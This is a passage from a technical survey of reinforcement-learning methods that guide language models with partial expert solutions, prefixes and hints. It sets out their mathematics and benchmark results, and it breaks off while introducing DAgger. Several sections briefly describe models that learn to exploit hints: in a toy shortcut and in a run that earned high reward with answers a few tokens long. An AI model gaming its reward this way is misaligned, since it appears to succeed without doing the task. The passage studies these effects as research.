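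They explain this with a toy model. A student moves along a line one place at a time, at first left or right at random, and earns a reward on reaching place $K$. The expert gets there in $T$ longer jumps. Imitation teaches the student nothing, because the student can't make such jumps, and unaided RL needs attempts of roughly $K^2$ moves to reach a reward. If the student starts from the expert's last stop, it has only the final gap to cross. It can then learn to cross the gap before that, and so on back to the start, with attempts of roughly $K^2/T$ moves. The proof covers a simplified BREAD that works backwards in this way and memorises each successful ending. The real algorithm doesn't memorise endings, and it uses binary search to choose where to cut the expert's solution.

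In POPE, Qu and colleagues choose each prefix once, before training. They test the starting model with prefixes of a human-written solution, cut at evenly spaced points, and keep the shortest one that yields at least one success. If none does, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They put the prefix in the prompt and train on hard problems equally often with and without it.

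PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, can work without an outside expert. In the main experiments, the starting model attempts each of 1,000 hard problems until it finds one correct solution. The trainer cuts that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gives 3,000 prefixed problems to train on alongside the 1,000 originals. The prefix sits at the start of the model's response instead of in the prompt. Finding the solutions takes a lot of compute, but a developer may already have them from earlier training runs.

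### How easy problems hold back hard ones

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 test attempts, and then added easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The table gives scores in percent. The hard problems are the training problems, tested without guidance, and AIME and HMMT are separate competitions.

| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
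|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Easy problems improved the AIME score but greatly reduced what the model learned from the hard ones. With guidance, most of that loss disappeared.

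The paper attributes the loss to ray interference, a known tendency of on-policy RL to keep improving where it already earns reward, at the expense of everything else. GRPO gets a usable group of eight about 94% of the time from a problem with a 30% success rate, but less than 5% of the time from one with a 0.6% success rate. Both problems update the same weights, so the frequent updates from the easy one can undo or crowd out what the model learns from the hard one.

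The table alone doesn't establish this. If the trainer draws problems evenly, hard ones make up only a fifth of the mix with 1,000 easy problems, so the model may have had less practice on them. POPE adds a guided copy of each hard problem, which raises their share to a third. A smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem is more convincing. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when trained on it with an unrelated easy problem than when trained on it alone. The effect of a closely related easy problem is unclear, because the paper describes it as a slight speed-up in one place and a slowdown in another.

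Qu and colleagues also explain why they don't train the model directly on the human solutions. People write solutions in a different style from the long reasoning that these models produce. Training on them for many passes makes the model memorise them, which leaves its outputs with too little randomness to explore during RL. If training stops early, the outputs have too much randomness, and the model can't write reliably in either style.

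Their results support this. Fine-tuning on full human solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard problems and cut the AIME score to 33.9%, far below the starting model's. Fine-tuning on the same prefixes as POPE, each followed by a correct completion from the model itself, gave 5.1% on the hard problems. Running RL afterwards solved barely more of the hard problems than running RL from the original model. They also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

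### Does practice with a prefix transfer to the whole problem?

A model that learns to finish solutions might still be unable to start them. *Reuse your FLOPs* uses the term back-generalization for improvement on the original problems after training only on prefixed versions. This can happen because a neural network uses the same weights for every text, so practice after a prefix can also change how the model writes the opening. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for every possible text, back-generalization couldn't happen, because that practice would leave the entries for the opening unchanged.

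The clearest test trained the model only on prefixes within a fixed range of lengths, then measured its accuracy at every length. Accuracy rose first near the trained range, then for shorter prefixes, and eventually with no prefix. When the training prefixes were all very long, transfer took much longer but was still measurable after 800 steps.

On one problem, the model also moved away from the approach common in its prefixes. More than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. That share fell steadily during training, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, initially in under 2% of responses, became more common. The same changes appeared in the model's answers to the original problem, which it never trained on. This evidence comes from counting keywords on two problems, so it shows that such transfer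 can happen but not how often.

In another experiment, the prompt contained one problem with its full solution, and the model trained on solving a second problem. When both needed similar reasoning about graphs, pass@4 reached 63% on the trained problem and 60% on the one in the prompt. Ordinary RL on the trained problem, without the solved problem in the prompt, raised pass@4 to only 18%. A pair of unrelated problems showed no such gain, and the model's probability of writing out the solution from the prompt barely rose, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned the answer it saw in every prompt.

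Qu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which they call stitching. With guidance, the model learns to succeed from some intermediate point, and then it only has to reach a similar point by itself. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so guided attempts also pass through positions close to the start of the problem. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing any of the prefix. Under this instruction, it did better with guidance and worse without it, as they expected. *Reuse your FLOPs* argues that stitching can't be the full explanation, because the openings of unguided answers also change. The two accounts are compatible, since revisiting early steps would give the shared weights more relevant training.

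The theory behind PrefixRL explains less than these experiments do. One theorem states that any policy with the highest possible total reward on prefixed and original problems also has the highest possible reward on the originals. It assumes that some policy the model could represent reproduces every recorded solution with certainty. That policy earns full reward on every problem, so any policy with the same total must also earn full reward on the originals. The theorem does not cover a run that ends below the highest possible total, where a model could finish every prefixed problem and still fail the originals.

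A second result shows that prefixes can exponentially reduce the number of attempts needed. If only one string of $H$ binary choices earns a reward, a learner without guidance has a $2^{-H}$ chance of finding it on each attempt. A learner that starts from points along the recorded solution can learn the last choice first and work backwards. The algorithm in the proof can start from any point in the solution, and half the time it also tries the recorded next token. PrefixRL as tested uses three fixed cut points and never tries the recorded token, so it has to rely on back-generalization for the early part of the solution.

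That transfer was substantial. On the original training problems, PrefixRL beat the strongest baseline, supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions followed by RL, by more than 45 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 30 with Qwen3-4B. Both methods used equal compute, including the search for solutions. The gains extended beyond the training problems, with the Llama model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 rising from 38.2% to 61.3%.

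Prefixes from Qwen worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own, but prefixes from Llama were less useful for Qwen. When Llama trained only on very long prefixes from Qwen, little transferred to the original problems even after 800 steps.

### The trade-off between success and familiarity

These results suggest giving the model no more of the solution than it needs, but they don't define the best amount. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for its method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG).

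They start from the solutions they would most like to train on, which are correct ones that the model wrote entirely by itself. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem and $\pi(y)$ its probability of writing $y$, the ideal distribution gives each correct solution the probability

$$\nu(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{p}$$

and gives wrong ones zero. Training on samples from $\nu$ raises $\log p$ on average. The trouble is that getting one such sample takes about $1/p$ attempts.

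ARG's substitute is to give the model a prefix $h$ of a reference solution $r$ and sample one continuation. If the result is correct, the trainer keeps it, and if not, the trainer uses the whole of $r$. This always yields a correct solution. Let $Q$ be its distribution. Two quantities determine how far $Q$ is from the ideal:

- The replacement probability $d$ is the chance that the model finishes correctly with an ending different from the reference's.
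- The remaining surprisal $S$ is $-\ln\pi(\text{rest of } r\mid h)$, which measures how unlikely the model finds the part of the reference that it hasn't seen.

A longer prefix usually raises $d$, but it can never raise $S$, because less of the reference is left.

$Q$ produces the reference with probability $1-d$, while the ideal gives it $\pi(r)/p$. Any other solution $y$ that $Q$ can produce has probability $\pi(y)/\pi(h)$ under $Q$ and $\pi(y)/p$ under the ideal. The KL divergence from $Q$ to the ideal is therefore

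$$D(Q\,\|\,\nu)=(1-d)\ln\frac{(1-d)\,p}{\pi(r)}+d\,\ln\frac{p}{\pi(h)}$$

Since $\pi(r)=\pi(h)\,e^{-S}$, the second logarithm equals $\ln\frac{p}{\pi(r)}-S$, and the expression simplifies to

$$D(Q\,\|\,\nu)=\ln\frac{p}{\pi(r)}-dS+(1-d)\ln(1-d)$$

The first term is the distance when the trainer always uses the reference, and it doesn't depend on the prefix. The last term lies between $-1/e\approx-0.37$ and 0. So the prefix with the largest $dS$ gives a distance within 0.37 of the smallest possible, and this difference is negligible when surprisals are in the tens or hundreds.

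The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the whole reference has a surprisal of 100. The first term is then $100+\ln(10^{-6})\approx 86.2$.

| Prefix | $d$ | $S$ | $dS$ | Distance to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | 100 | about 0 | 86.2 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 76.0 |
| Long | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 81.5 |

The model succeeds far more often with the long prefix, but the medium prefix gets closer to the ideal. With the long prefix, the model replaces only a short, fairly predictable ending, so almost all of the reference's unfamiliar text stays in the training text. With the medium prefix, the model usually fails and the trainer uses the reference instead, but each success replaces half of the unfamiliar text.

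The ideal distribution includes every response that passes the check. On a hard problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, many of those responses may be lucky guesses, so a good prefix might lead to sounder reasoning than the ideal distribution does.

The trainer can calculate $S$ for every possible cut in a single pass over the reference, but estimating $d$ for each cut and each problem would take too many samples. Wang and colleagues instead learn one set of preferences for all problems, though it can be wrong for a particular problem. ARG chooses whether to leave the model all, half or a quarter of the reference's surprisal. If the model succeeds with a new ending, that choice scores the fraction of surprisal left; otherwise it scores 0. The average score is $dS$ divided by the surprisal of the whole reference, so a policy-gradient update on these scores favours the choices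 with the largest $dS$ relative to the reference. Wang and colleagues prove in a second theorem that this update is unbiased and that a high average score means a small average distance, up to a similar correction.

The trade-off also appeared in training. Late in the run with Qwen3-8B, the model succeeded 43.8% of the time when a quarter of the surprisal was left and 23.7% when half was left. The average score was higher with half left (0.099 versus 0.080), so ARG shifted toward the shorter prefix.

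### Adding the finished solution to an all-failure group

ARG intervenes only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. It then samples eight continuations and replaces up to four of the failures with correct results. It first uses successes produced without a prefix, and includes at most one produced with a prefix. If no continuation succeeds, it inserts the reference solution. The update trains the model on the whole inserted solution, including any prefix, as a response to the original question. Each token gets its full weight, without LUFFY's factor $p_t$.

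Wang and colleagues work out what such an insertion does to the policy. With 0/1 rewards and one inserted solution $Y$ drawn from $Q$, GRPO pushes $Y$ up and the remaining failures down. For a correct solution, $\ln\pi_\theta(Y)=\ln p_\theta+\ln\nu_\theta(Y)$, so pushing $Y$ up raises both the chance of success and the share of successes that look like $Y$. Pushing down typical failures lowers $\ln(1-p_\theta)$. Together, the expected update is proportional to

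$$\nabla_\theta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta}{1-p_\theta}-D(Q\,\|\,\nu_\theta)\right]$$

with $Q$ held fixed. The first term raises the odds of success, and the second pulls the model's correct solutions towards the kind that the trainer inserted.

If the inserted solution comes from the ideal distribution, the second term has no gradient, which leaves the true gradient of $p_\theta$ divided by $p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, this multiplies the true gradient by about a million. Insertion therefore removes Le Roux and colleagues' objection that the true gradient is too weak to learn from rare successes, without changing the direction of the update. If the trainer always inserts the reference, the second term favours that one text over every other correct solution, which is the imitation that a good prefix is meant to reduce.

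### How Adaptive Reference Guidance performed

The experiments used about 11,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues tested each model on 150 questions from five competition sets, with 12 responses per question. The table gives pass@12 and the average accuracy of single responses, in percent. SAGE guides the model with hints, and OPSD uses the model itself, given the solution, as a teacher for each token.

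| Method | Qwen3-4B, pass@12 | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-8B, pass@12 | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.67 | 15.89 | 41.33 | 16.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.33 | 15.17 | 65.33 | 23.72 |
| OPSD | 42.67 | 17.89 | 51.33 | 24.72 |
| GRPO | 64.00 | 38.44 | 62.67 | 34.83 |
| SAGE | 62.67 | 35.44 | 66.00 | 40.28 |
| LUFFY | 64.67 | 38.72 | 67.33 | 38.83 |
| BREAD | 66.67 | 43.33 | 67.33 | 42.67 |
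| ARG | 67.33 | 41.11 | 70.00 | 42.28 |

ARG had the highest pass@12 on both models, but it beat BREAD by only one question out of 150 on the smaller model and four on the larger. BREAD had the higher average accuracy on both, by 2.2 and 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that ARG helps most on problems the model rarely solves, where one success in 12 counts fully towards pass@12 but adds little to the average. However, BREAD intervenes on much the same problems, and it masks the prefix while ARG trains on it. The results therefore give no clear reason to prefer either treatment.

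Qwen3-4B did much worse than with plain GRPO when the trainer inserted the complete reference, without any continuations, into every group where all attempts had failed. Its pass@12 was 56.67% and its average was 28.44%. This supports using the reference as a starting point instead of a target. It also qualifies the earlier finding that expert solutions help when used only on failed problems, since here they did harm at full token weight.

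The evidence for the $dS$ rule itself is weaker. When ARG scored all successes equally, regardless of how much surprisal was left, average accuracy fell by 6.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 10.4 on Qwen3-8B. But on Qwen3-4B, both versions preferred the same prefix level for most of training and found usable continuations for 66.0% and 65.9% of failed groups, so the choice of prefix can hardly explain the 6.4-point gap.

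Using the eight extra samples for attempts without a prefix, and inserting any that succeeded, gave 60.00% and 34.00%, both also below plain GRPO. Those successes are the model's own correct solutions, which are ideal according to the theory. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

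## If a hint was in the prompt during sampling, which prompt should the update use?

POPE, BREAD and PrefixRL give the model part of a solution during training and rely on what it learns carrying over to the question alone. The model sees hints in training but not in use, which *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) calls the off-context problem. Because the model wrote the attempt itself, the trainer can compute its probability both with the hint and without it. LUFFY had no such probability for R1's solutions and set it to 1. The trainer must then decide which of the two probabilities to use, and where in the update.

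### Three updates for the same attempt

Let $x$ be the question, $h$ the hint, and $y$ an attempt that the model wrote after seeing both. The update makes $y$ more or less likely under whichever prompt is used in the numerator of the importance ratio. The denominator should be the probability of $y$ when the model sampled it.

| Update | Ratio for token $t$ | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hint | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}$ | Reward with the hint present |
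| Drop the hint, no correction | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$ | Resemblance to hinted successes and distance from hinted failures |
| Drop the hint and correct | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}$ | Reward without the hint, if the ratio covers the whole response |

If the update keeps the hint in the prompt, it is an ordinary on-policy update, but it trains the model to answer the question with help. POPE and BREAD work this way. So does PrefixRL, because masking a prefix removes it from the training targets but leaves it in the text the model continues.

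Dropping the hint without a correction trains the model on the right prompt, but treats the attempt as if the model had produced it unaided. If the trainer uses only successes, this is supervised fine-tuning on solutions that the model wrote with help. If the trainer also uses hinted failures, the update can keep lowering the probability of attempts that the model would rarely make without the hint, which is the runaway effect Le Roux and colleagues described.

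The corrected update weights the sampled text by its probability given the plain prompt divided by its probability given the hinted prompt. If a single ratio covers the whole response, this is exact importance sampling, and the update's average is the true gradient of the expected reward without the hint.

### Two methods that supply hinted attempts

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the hint in the prompt for the update. DeepSeek-R1 turns each reference solution into three kinds of hint: the key concept, a plan, and a concrete calculation step. The model being trained gets no hints for the first 15% of training, since many early failures come from problems, such as answer formatting, that it soon fixes. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the trainer tries hints from the most abstract to the most concrete until one leads to a success. The successful attempt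 replaces a random failure in the group.

The update scores that attempt under the hinted prompt and the remaining failures under the plain one. Direct training on the plain prompt therefore only pushes the model away from failures, and anything it learns about succeeding must carry over from the hinted prompt. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, versus 45.2% with GRPO and 46.6% with LUFFY. Offering hints from the first step lowered the score to 46.2%, so most of the gain depended on letting the model work alone first.

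*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) drops the hint for the update and uses no importance ratio. The method divides a reference solution into equal parts and reveals some of them as a hint. It adds a part after an epoch in which the model never solves the problem, and removes one after an epoch in which it does. A hinted attempt enters training only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt at the same problem. RGPO then applies a supervised loss to that attempt under the plain prompt, alongside ordinary RL on the unaided attempts. Hinted failures never enter training, so they can't cause runaway updates.

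Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with RGPO. It averaged 21.8% when trained with HINT, the best of the other guidance methods tested, and 19.7% with GRPO.

### When practice with a hint teaches the wrong habit

Agrawal and colleagues give a toy case in which keeping the hint selects the worst possible policy. A model chooses between a shortcut and a robust method. The shortcut always works with the hint and never works without it, as copying an answer from the hint would. The robust method works with probability $\beta$ either way. If the model takes the shortcut with probability $s$, its average rewards are

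$$J_{\text{plain}}=(1-s)\beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{hinted}}=s+(1-s)\beta$$

With $\beta=0.3$, a model that never takes the shortcut gets a reward of 0.3 under both prompts. A model that always takes it gets 1 with the hint and 0 without it. Training on the hinted objective raises $s$, the probability of taking the shortcut, to 1.

The example assumes that the model takes the shortcut equally often with or without the hint. A real model might copy only when the hint is there and reason otherwise, in which case the practice would be wasted but harmless.

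Phan and colleagues saw hint dependence in both a simulation and a real training run. They simulated problems that require a short sequence of decisions, some of which the starting model got right only by chance. A model that always trained with the full solution in view fell to 1%, the chance level, when the solution was removed. RGPO reached 99.5% on hard test problems, while GRPO stayed at 0%. RGPO accepted only about seven hinted attempts per run, but these were enough because the same hard decisions recurred across problems. In the real training run, where full hints were always present, the model soon earned high rewards with answers a few tokens long but did poorly on validation problems without hints.

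Both of these runs gave the model the complete solution every time. POPE also trains on the plain question, and PrefixRL truncates its prefixes. Both methods improved unaided performance in their own experiments. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid dependence by scoring each candidate hint partly on how much the resulting correct attempts rely on it, since successes that rely heavily on a hint are unlikely to help when the hint is removed. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how a model absorbs such help and then manages without it.

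### How the correction redistributes credit

Off-Context GRPO makes one change to GRPO, which is to use the corrected ratio for hinted attempts. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a version with one ratio per response. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving the problem unaided and $q$ its chance with the hint. Averaged over correct hinted attempts, the ratio before any update is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi(y\mid x,h)}{q}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,h)}=\frac{p}{q}$$

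The hinted probabilities cancel, leaving $p/q$, where $p$ is the total probability of a correct answer without the hint. The same steps give $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for wrong attempts. A useful hint makes $q$ larger than $p$, so the correction reduces the average credit for a success and increases the average penalty for a failure.

Suppose a hint raises the success rate from $p=0.01$ to $q=0.5$. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure has an advantage of −0.5.

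| | Average ratio | Advantage before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted success | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | +0.5 | +0.01 |
| Hinted failure | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | −0.5 | −0.99 |

Success credit falls to 2% of its original size and the failure penalty rises to 198%.

Agrawal and colleagues consider this a sensible way to assign credit. They give the example of proving that $|a\cdot b|\le\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert$. If the hint only suggests looking at $\lVert a-b\rVert^2\ge 0$ and the model works out the rest, they expect a ratio close to 1, so the success keeps its credit. If the hint contains the whole argument and the model repeats it, the ratio is tiny.

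But their lemma implies that a hint can hardly be both light and effective. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the successes sampled with it keep 2% of their credit on average, however short the hint is. Some successes may keep much more, but the average stays close to full credit only when the hint hardly helps.

### The correction restores the weak signal

The trainer added the hint because unaided attempts produced almost nothing to reinforce, but the correction removes most of the reinforcement the hint supplied. The larger penalties for failure don't make up for this. At $p=0.01$, 99% of unaided attempts fail, so failures have nearly the same distribution as all unaided attempts, and penalizing all attempts equally changes almost nothing.

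The two-answer model from earlier, in which $p$ depends on a single logit, shows how much the correction changes the update. Half of the hinted attempts succeed. After correction, the successes contribute $0.5\times0.01\times0.99=0.00495$ to the gradient, and the failures contribute the same amount, $0.5\times0.99\times0.01$. The total is 0.0099, which equals the true gradient $p(1-p)$. Without the correction, the update would be 0.25, about 25 times as large.

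Because the correction is unbiased, the average corrected update equals the gradient that unaided training would follow, whatever the hint. Agrawal and colleagues point out that failed samples still produce an update when $p$ is close to zero, but on average their contribution also shrinks in proportion to $p$.

The hint can give the trainer usable groups more often. Eight unaided attempts at $p=0.01$ include both successes and failures less than 8% of the time, while eight hinted attempts at $q=0.5$ do so 99% of the time. Successes are then fifty times as common and each counts for a fiftieth as much, which makes the estimate less noisy if the ratios don't vary much between attempts.

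An uncorrected update can learn much faster when the model rarely succeeds at first. For a simplified model with two possible responses, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected training time under RGPO grows only with $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the initial chance of success, while plain GRPO needs a time at least proportional to $1/p_0$. Exact correction would lose this speed because its average update is proportional to $p$, the current chance of success. However, RGPO reinforces any response that passes the check with a hint, including solutions that the model would have no good reason to attempt from the question alone.

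### What the training loss keeps

The theorem applies to one ratio per response, but Off-Context GRPO trains with a separate ratio for each token, as GRPO does. For example, if a successful 200-token response has a whole-response ratio of 0.02, applying that ratio would leave every token with 2% of its credit. With per-token ratios, if the hint affected every token equally, each token's ratio is $0.02^{1/200}\approx0.98$, so each keeps 98% of its credit. If the hint affected only one decisive token, that token keeps 2% and the other 199 keep all of theirs.

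Either way, most of the positive signal remains, which may be why the method can learn from problems where exact correction would leave almost none. But token ratios don't correct the state-distribution gap, so the loss no longer targets unaided reward exactly. The claim of unbiasedness therefore applies to the version that Agrawal and colleagues analysed, not the one they trained.

Clipping adds another bias. Agrawal and colleagues make a single update on each batch, so in their runs a hinted token's ratio differs from 1 only because of the hint. The clip at 0.8 and 1.2 then has these effects:

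| Token | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| In a success | Keeps its reduced weight | Loses its gradient |
| In a failure | Loses its gradient | Keeps its enlarged weight |

The model gives some steps a higher probability without the hint than with it. When such a step succeeds, it should get extra credit but gets none, whereas when it fails, it gets the full extra penalty.

*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) corrects for the hint with one weight per response, limited on a logarithmic scale. It tracks changes in the policy separately, using an ordinary token ratio under the plain prompt. *Beacon* (2026), which trains agents to reason about images, uses the same combined token ratio as Off-Context GRPO.

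Agrawal and colleagues also bound the noise. If each of the hint's $n$ tokens changes the log-probability of the next response token by at most $\eta$, the hint's contribution to that token's ratio lies between $e^{-n\eta}$ and $e^{n\eta}$. They conclude that trainers should use the shortest guidance that produces a success. The bound applies to each token separately, so the product over a long response can still vary widely. Length is also an imperfect guide to $\eta$, since a short hint that states only the final answer can change some probabilities greatly.

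### How Off-Context GRPO performed

The main experiment used MATH, a collection of competition problems with written solutions. Agrawal and colleagues started with 5,586 training problems from the three hardest of its five levels and kept the 595 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 64 attempts. As guidance, they put the opening of the written solution in the prompt. For each problem, they tried 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 100% of the solution, stopping when at least one of eight attempts succeeded. At 100%, the model only had to rephrase the solution.

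The researchers trained on each problem both with and without its guidance, for four passes through the data and with 16 attempts per prompt. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original weights fixed. An adaptive variant instead chose the amount of guidance during training, after the model had failed without help.

The table gives scores in percent, all measured without guidance. The benchmark averages cover AIME contests from 1983 to 2026, Gaokao2023 (from China's university entrance exam) and OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems.

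| Method | 595 training problems, pass@1 | 595 training problems, pass@16 | Benchmarks, pass@1 | Benchmarks, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.7 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 49.0 |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 7.0 | 27.8 | 49.6 |
| PrefixRL | 4.0 | 11.8 | 28.4 | 50.3 |
| BREAD | 5.7 | 13.8 | 29.5 | 50.7 |
| POPE | 6.8 | 13.2 | 30.3 | 51.4 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 2.5 | 10.0 | 30.8 | 51.0 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 6.2 | 14.8 | 31.7 | 51.4 |

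The fixed version had the highest benchmark pass@1, 3.9 points above GRPO. POPE is the most informative comparison because it trained on the same guided prompts and differed mainly in keeping the guidance in the update. It scored 1.4 points lower than the fixed version, mostly because of Gaokao2023, where POPE scored 48.9% and Off-Context GRPO scored 51.6%. Each of these scores varied by about two points between the three training runs. The untrained model scored 44.2% on Gaokao2023 in this comparison and 42.0% in another in the same paper, so the measurement can shift by 2.2 points without any training, almost as much as the 2.7-point gap between the two methods.

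The gains in pass@16 were weak. Off-Context GRPO only tied with POPE on average, and it scored below plain GRPO on OmniMath (44.3% vs. 45.9%). The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but there is little evidence that it could solve many new ones.

POPE also scored higher on the 595 training problems, at 6.8% against 6.2%, though the difference is within the variation between runs. The correction is supposed to optimise unaided success on these problems, but POPE did at least as well with the "wrong" objective.

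Agrawal and colleagues reimplemented POPE, BREAD and PrefixRL and ran them with the same model, data and settings. This makes the comparison cleaner but may not show the older methods at their best. For example, PrefixRL originally took its prefixes from the model's own correct solutions, but here it took them from the written solutions in MATH. Each fixed-guidance run also lasted only about 150 updates, whereas transfer from long prefixes took hundreds of updates in PrefixRL's own experiments.

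### Smaller models and written hints

The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, selecting new hard problems for each. These results come from one training run per method. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Method | 3B, training problems | 3B, benchmarks | 1.5B, training problems | 1.5B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 23.5 | 1.8 | 17.6 |
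| PrefixRL | 4.5 | 23.4 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| BREAD | 4.7 | 22.7 | 2.4 | 17.5 |
| POPE | 6.1 | 24.0 | 2.9 | 17.9 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 1.3 | 25.2 | 2.5 | 19.4 |

Off-Context GRPO again led on the benchmarks, while PrefixRL and BREAD fell below GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at carrying over what they learn from guided prompts. But POPE stayed above GRPO at both sizes, so this can't be true of every method that keeps the guidance. Off-Context GRPO's pass@16 was slightly below GRPO's at both sizes.

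The 3-billion-parameter model solved 6.1% of its training problems when trained with POPE but only 1.3% with Off-Context GRPO, barely more than with GRPO. We would expect this if the correction removed much of the positive signal. It's harder to explain why the model trained with Off-Context GRPO did best on the benchmarks. Most of its lead came from Gaokao2023, and the lead could be chance because there was only one run.

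Verbal hints helped less than the opening parts of written solutions. In a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, GRPO averaged 28.3% on five benchmarks, while Off-Context GRPO averaged 28.0% with hints fixed in advance and 29.7% with hints chosen during training.

### What happened without the correction

Agrawal and colleagues also trained on guided attempts as if the model had written them unaided. The gradients grew, then spiked, and the reward collapsed. The researchers attribute this instability to excessive credit for successes that depended heavily on the guidance.

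RGPO also gives hinted successes full credit under the plain prompt, and it trains without collapsing. Unlike the uncorrected run, it accepts only successes, and few of them, so hinted failures may have harmed that run more than hinted successes did. A run with hinted successes but no hinted failures would test this, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report one.

### Earlier tests of the same ratio

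*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, introduced this ratio more than a year before Off-Context GRPO. Its method, Guide-GRPO, samples a second set of attempts with a hint whenever the first set all fail. Leaving the hint out of the denominator made training unstable, which is consistent with the later collapse.

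With the corrected ratio and the usual clip, training diverged after about 50 steps, so Nath and colleagues removed the clip. They argue that clipping inflates the many small ratios that hinted attempts produce. But GRPO's formula uses a small ratio unchanged for a success and removes the gradient for a failure. The imbalance between clipped successes and unclipped failures is a more plausible cause of the divergence.

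Without the clip, Guide-GRPO raised average pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.3% to 51.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model. On a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote longer responses, it raised the average from 52.9% to 56.3%. When the 7-billion-parameter model also wrote longer responses, it gained only 0.3 points. Giving hints on every problem, even when the model didn't need them, lowered the smaller model's score with shorter responses to 41.0%.

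*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio with hints that contain no part of a solution. When every attempt fails, the prompt lists the model's own wrong answers and tells it to avoid them. If the responses hit the length limit, the prompt asks for a shorter one. Correct hinted attempts then replace failures in the group, and the update uses LUFFY's shaping function instead of the clip. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 41.7% for GRPO with extra unhinted attempts. Tang and colleagues report that the ratio was necessary. It should also do little harm here, because a list of wrong answers probably changes the model's reasoning far less than the opening of a solution does.

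The other direct comparison between keeping the hint and correcting for its absence favours keeping it. Zhang and colleagues ran Scaf-GRPO with the corrected ratio and averaged 47.3%, compared with 45.2% for GRPO and 50.9% for ordinary Scaf-GRPO, which keeps the hint. The correction put far more tokens' ratios outside the clip range, which they take as evidence of lost signal. But many of those tokens would have kept their gradients, because a token in a successful response loses its gradient only when its ratio exceeds the upper limit.

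The 3.6-point gap is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because nearly three-quarters of it comes from six problems, two on each of three small contest sets. Both results could hold in their own settings, since Scaf-GRPO inserts a single hinted success among unaided failures, while Off-Context GRPO trains on whole groups of hinted attempts.

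## What happens when a teacher corrects an attempt partway through?

A teacher that lets the model start first can respond to the model's mistakes, which isn't possible with hints and prefixes because they are supplied before the model writes anything. The idea is older than language models and comes from research on imitation learning.

### Learning from the states a learner reaches

Suppose a driving program copies an expert and, at each step, has a 1% chance of a mistake that takes it off the expert's path. Suppose also that it never gets back, because it has no training data from there. Over 100 steps, it spends about 37 steps off the path on average, instead of the one step a 1% error rate might suggest. This happens because each action changes the program's next input, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are independent.

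Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger for this problem. It works in rounds. In round $t$, the expert $\pi^*$ and the current learner $\hat\pi_t$ share control:

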